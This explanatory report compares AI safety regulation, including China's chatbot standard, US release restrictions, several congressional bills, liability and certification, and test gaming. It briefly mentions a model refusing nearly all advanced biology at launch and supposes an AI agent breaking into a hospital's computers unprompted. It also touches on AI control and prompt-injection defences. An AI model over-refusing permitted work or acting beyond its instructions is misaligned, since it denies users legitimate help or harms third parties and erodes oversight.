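A company must also sample each source of training data, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source.

The last row of the table is unusual because it limits over-refusal. Without it, a company could pass the other tests of its chatbot's answers by making the chatbot refuse almost everything. But the limit applies only to the subjects tested. The questions a model should answer must cover topics such as Chinese culture, geography, occupations and health, but they don't have to cover virology. A model could therefore block nearly all advanced biology, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did at launch, and still pass.

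Parts of the standard prescribe specific techniques. Companies must filter all their training data and check users' messages with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers. The recommended assessment method uses at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers, updated monthly.

The pass marks for training data are too loose to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A collection of 400 million documents could contain 8 million unacceptable ones and still pass the software check, but a few thousand papers may be enough to teach a model about dangerous viruses. The list of risks doesn't mention biological weapons or hacking by name, so a test based on it might not have detected the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

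There is little public evidence on whether the tests have made Chinese chatbots safer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Political speech in the same test

The first group of risks on China's list is content that violates "socialist core values". This group covers promoting terrorism and obscenity, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The standard requires chatbots to refuse questions that obviously invite such content.

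A company can't pass the test by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, because the test must include questions the chatbot should answer about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects without saying anything the authorities forbid. For example, it should explain how the National People's Congress works, but would probably have to refuse to write an essay calling for an end to one-party rule.

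The combined score is hard for outsiders to interpret because a model that refuses 95 percent of the forbidden questions may be good at rejecting terrorist propaganda, suppressing dissent, or both. The power to require filters for weapons information also lets a government require filters for criticism of itself. Limiting the regulator to a short list of physical dangers set out in the law would reduce that risk.

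### Restrictions without a published standard

In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme. Mythos's hacking abilities had already alarmed some politicians. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, decided to back a federal bill with Republican Jay Obernolte because of them, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

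The administration continued to intervene. ARI wrote in its later blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the government was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

Blocking a release gives a developer a much stronger reason to add safeguards than a $1 million fine does, because the company earns nothing from a model it can't sell. But if officials don't say what they want, the developer can't tell which safeguard would satisfy them and may choose whichever it can install fastest or explain to them most easily. Secret criteria also make it hard to tell whether the government is treating competitors equally.

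The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since required frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

All three of the main federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues:

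| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Does every release need approval? | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards |
| Who sets the safety standard? | No binding federal standard | The regulator, by granting or refusing approval | The government |

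Trahan and Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, but Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by early December. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. One set would cover the licensing of the independent organisations, and another would contain minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. These requirements probably concern what a plan must cover, since Hashim and colleagues found no binding safety standards in the revised bill.

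Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organisation would judge whether a developer's plan is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly. A separate auditor would check whether the company follows the plan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. This goes further than Illinois law, which allows a company with a weak plan to pass its audit. The Act's July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

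Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require approval before every release of an advanced model, giving the administration's existing practice a basis in law. The developer would have to satisfy the regulator before selling the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to intervene to stop a sale.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, because one of its sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican. Government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before release.

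It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer. In the earlier inequality, this would raise s, the share of the harm that the company bears. Hashim and colleagues mention no similar change in the other two bills.

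None of the bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, specifies a particular technique, such as a classifier or a watermark. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026. An inspector could check this ability fairly easily by asking for a demonstration, but a kill switch would not work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

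Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Senate negotiators had discussed a broader duty in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have required AI companies to take reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to ask senators to let the government set binding standards and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

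### Minimum standards that can only rise

ARI's blueprint would keep developers' safety plans but require them to meet federal minimum standards. It would apply to companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their plans would have to cover five areas: weapons (such as biological and nuclear ones), hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

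The regulator would review the standards on a fixed schedule and could not lower the level of safety they require. Suppose it first requires a biology filter to withstand expert attackers for 20 hours on average. One developer then shows that its filter lasts 60 hours at little cost, so the regulator raises the minimum to 40 hours for all developers. If the next generation of models proves harder to protect, the minimum stays at 40 hours, and developers have to improve their filters before releasing those models.

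A government-set safety standard would stop companies from weakening their plans under pressure from competitors. It could also encourage the best developer to publish its results, because that developer would already meet the new minimum while its rivals would have to spend money to catch up.

However, a mistaken standard could be hard to correct. Early American crash tests led carmakers to install air bags that were too forceful for children, and a rule that could only become stricter might have delayed gentler ones. ARI partly addresses this by letting the regulator relax technical requirements if advances in safety research allow this without reducing the margin of safety. The regulator would still have to prove that a change was safe before correcting an error.

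Government examiners would check separately whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. Private organisations might later help with the first check, but ARI would leave the second permanently to the government. ARI would also allow emergency orders to stop a model's development or use. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

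### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments start with broad principles and write more detailed rules as they learn. A principle might state that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, while a detailed rule might require a particular method of testing for dangerous abilities. Detailed rules give companies more certainty, but they can also encourage companies to meet the formal requirements without serving their purpose.

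Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start by requiring developers to follow the principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how they do so, and urgently building up regulators' skills. They accept that some requirements could be detailed from the outset.

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks change quickly and nobody understands them well, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, that regulators have limited knowledge, that regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they can design better ones, and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, more detailed rules may be preferable.

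The assumptions fit some safety techniques better than others. Defences against prompt injection are new and still stop agents from completing many tasks, so a principle is safer than a rule requiring one design. Filters against sexual deepfakes are more mature, and governments understand the harm fairly well, so they could write a detailed test now. The last assumption holds for a company with hundreds of lawyers, but a small firm building a chatbot may need to know exactly what the law requires.

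This proposal needs close supervision, because a principle that nobody can enforce is little better than a voluntary promise. The three state laws on safety plans give companies much of the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but none lets a regulator reject a weak plan.

### Conditions on government contracts

Governments can also require safeguards in the AI systems they buy, though this affects only companies that want the contracts. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year, including lost sales, and the developer makes $50 million a year in profit from government contracts. The developer will install the safeguard to keep the contracts, even if it bears none of the harm the safeguard prevents.

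A government contract can set more specific requirements than a law, because the government can change them when the contract comes up for renewal. But a company might run a required safeguard only in the version it sells to the government, so the contract would have to cover the company's public products too.

Governments can also use purchasing conditions to make political demands about what chatbots say. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. American companies can still sell other models to the public, so the order has a much narrower reach than China's standard.

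### Private certification and protection from lawsuits

Some proposals offer developers legal protection if a private organisation certifies their safeguards. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. This appeals to companies because they know in advance what they must do to avoid a lawsuit.

In an invented example, an AI product causes $30 million of harm a year, and lawsuits make the company pay $10 million of it. A safeguard costing $6 million would halve the harm but reduce the company's legal bill by only $5 million, so the company leaves it out. If certification requires the safeguard and removes all liability, the company pays $6 million instead of $10 million and has a good reason to adopt it. Victims would lose their compensation, but their uncompensated losses would fall from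 $20 million to $15 million.

Victims as a group are also better off in this example, because they now bear $15 million of uncompensated harm instead of $20 million. But if the safeguard prevented only a fifth of the harm, they would bear $24 million. If certification gives full protection from lawsuits, it helps victims in this example only if it prevents more than a third of the harm.

The certifier therefore has to be strict, but the developers it certifies may be its customers, and a lenient certifier could attract more business. To counter this, ARI proposes that once the market matures, two private organisations examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. ARI also opposes treating compliance with federal rules as grounds for immunity, or even for a legal presumption in a company's favour.

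Supporters of private certification expect competition to improve the tests. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could help if certifiers lost their licences or had to pay when a certified product caused serious harm. But when disasters are rare, a careless certifier could stay in business for years before anyone discovered its mistakes.

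Certification doesn't have to include protection from lawsuits. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes voluntary markets that states are building for risks such as unreliable business agents and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. It argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks. A mandatory system has less need to reward developers with legal protection, because they must take part anyway.

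### Safety techniques change quickly

Freedman argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. Anthropic's quick redesign of its weapons classifiers supports this. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law.

The list of 10,000 keywords in China's standard may add little if a company already has a good classifier that evaluates whole sentences. But companies can update the keywords and test questions without waiting for a new standard. A legislature could similarly set the goal in a law and let a regulator revise the tests. Even this takes time, since China's national standard took effect 21 months after the first Chinese document.

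A performance standard lasts longer than a rule that requires a particular mechanism, but it can also become outdated. A test that uses only single questions may miss attacks that spread a request over a long conversation, whatever filter the company uses, so the regulator needs the power to change the test as well as the pass mark.

### Choosing what outsiders can check

Buck Shlegeris points out in a post for Redwood Research that lawmakers who require a specific safeguard have to choose it in advance, and have to base the choice partly on how easily outsiders can verify it. For example, a regulator can count the keywords on a blocklist in minutes, but the count is a poor measure of how many dangerous requests get through.

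Shlegeris concludes that researchers should put more effort into techniques that still work when the company installing them doesn't sincerely care about the result. This is one reason he favours AI control, a group of methods that aim to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. He thinks outsiders can test such methods more reliably than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

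The same reasoning favours some of the techniques described earlier over others, because they are easier to check. An inspector with access to a company's systems can test a biology filter by sending messages from many kinds of account. Such a test might have revealed that Anthropic's filter was off for some contractors. Checking that a company has removed every dangerous document from its training data is much harder. But ease of checking shouldn't be the only criterion, because filtering the training data may be the only one of these safeguards that lasts in an open-weight model.

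### Whether regulators have the skills

A government that sets safety standards needs people who understand the models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as the staff who carry it out. Much of that work could fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

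ARI thinks the government can build the necessary expertise but may struggle with the volume of work. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and examiners test each model in five areas of risk, for a total of 100 examinations. If each examination takes four people three weeks, the regulator needs about 26 full-time examiners. With 15 developers and eight releases each, it would need almost 160.

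Even the larger number is small for a national regulator. Hiring the right people is harder, because AI companies can pay them much more. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of the national laboratories. Private organisations could do some of the work, but the government would need to keep testing models itself, or it would eventually be unable to tell whether those organisations were doing a good job.

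Regulators also don't have to invent the safeguards. An official who can't design a better probe than Anthropic's may still be able to check how often it fails and ask why a competitor has nothing similar.

### Whether large companies gain

A large company can often afford to comply with a new rule more easily than a small one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Strict rules could therefore protect today's leading developers from new competitors.

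Thresholds reduce this problem. ARI's blueprint would cover only a handful of developers, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would usually fall outside it. But a small developer with a dangerous model might also escape the rules, especially as training becomes more efficient. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually base it on what models can do.

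Large companies may gain more by helping to write weak rules than by surviving strict ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

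Developers also helped to write China's standard, whose listed drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state institutes. Their knowledge was probably useful, and any regulator would want similar advice. But companies that advise on a standard shouldn't also decide how strict it is, which is why ARI would leave the final decision to the government.

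### Training for the test

A company that must pass a test to sell a product has a reason to improve its score in ways that don't make the product safer. China's standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve their model and then test it again. This is sensible during development, but a high score is weak evidence of safety if the final assessment uses the same questions.

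A company that tests its own model can also repeat the test until the model passes. Suppose a model refuses 93 percent of the questions it should refuse, when China's pass mark is 95 percent. On a random sample of 300 questions, it has about a 10 percent chance of passing. If the company runs the test ten times with a new sample each time, the model has about a 65 percent chance of passing at least once. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024, AGORA copy) applies to companies that carry out their own assessments. The newer standard is also meant for authorities and outside testers, who have less reason to repeat the test until a model passes.

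Examiners can make cheating harder by keeping their questions secret, changing them often, recording every attempt, and comparing test results with how the product behaves in use. ARI wants staff who inspect the company as well as staff who test its models. A model test might reveal a dangerous ability that the company ignored, and an inspection might show that the company skipped a test its plan required.

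Secret tests make it harder for a company to know exactly what it must achieve, and for the public to judge whether the test is fair. A regulator could publish the method, the pass mark and some old questions while keeping the current ones secret, as schools do with exams. In tests about biological weapons, it might have to keep even the old questions secret, because a good question can contain dangerous information.
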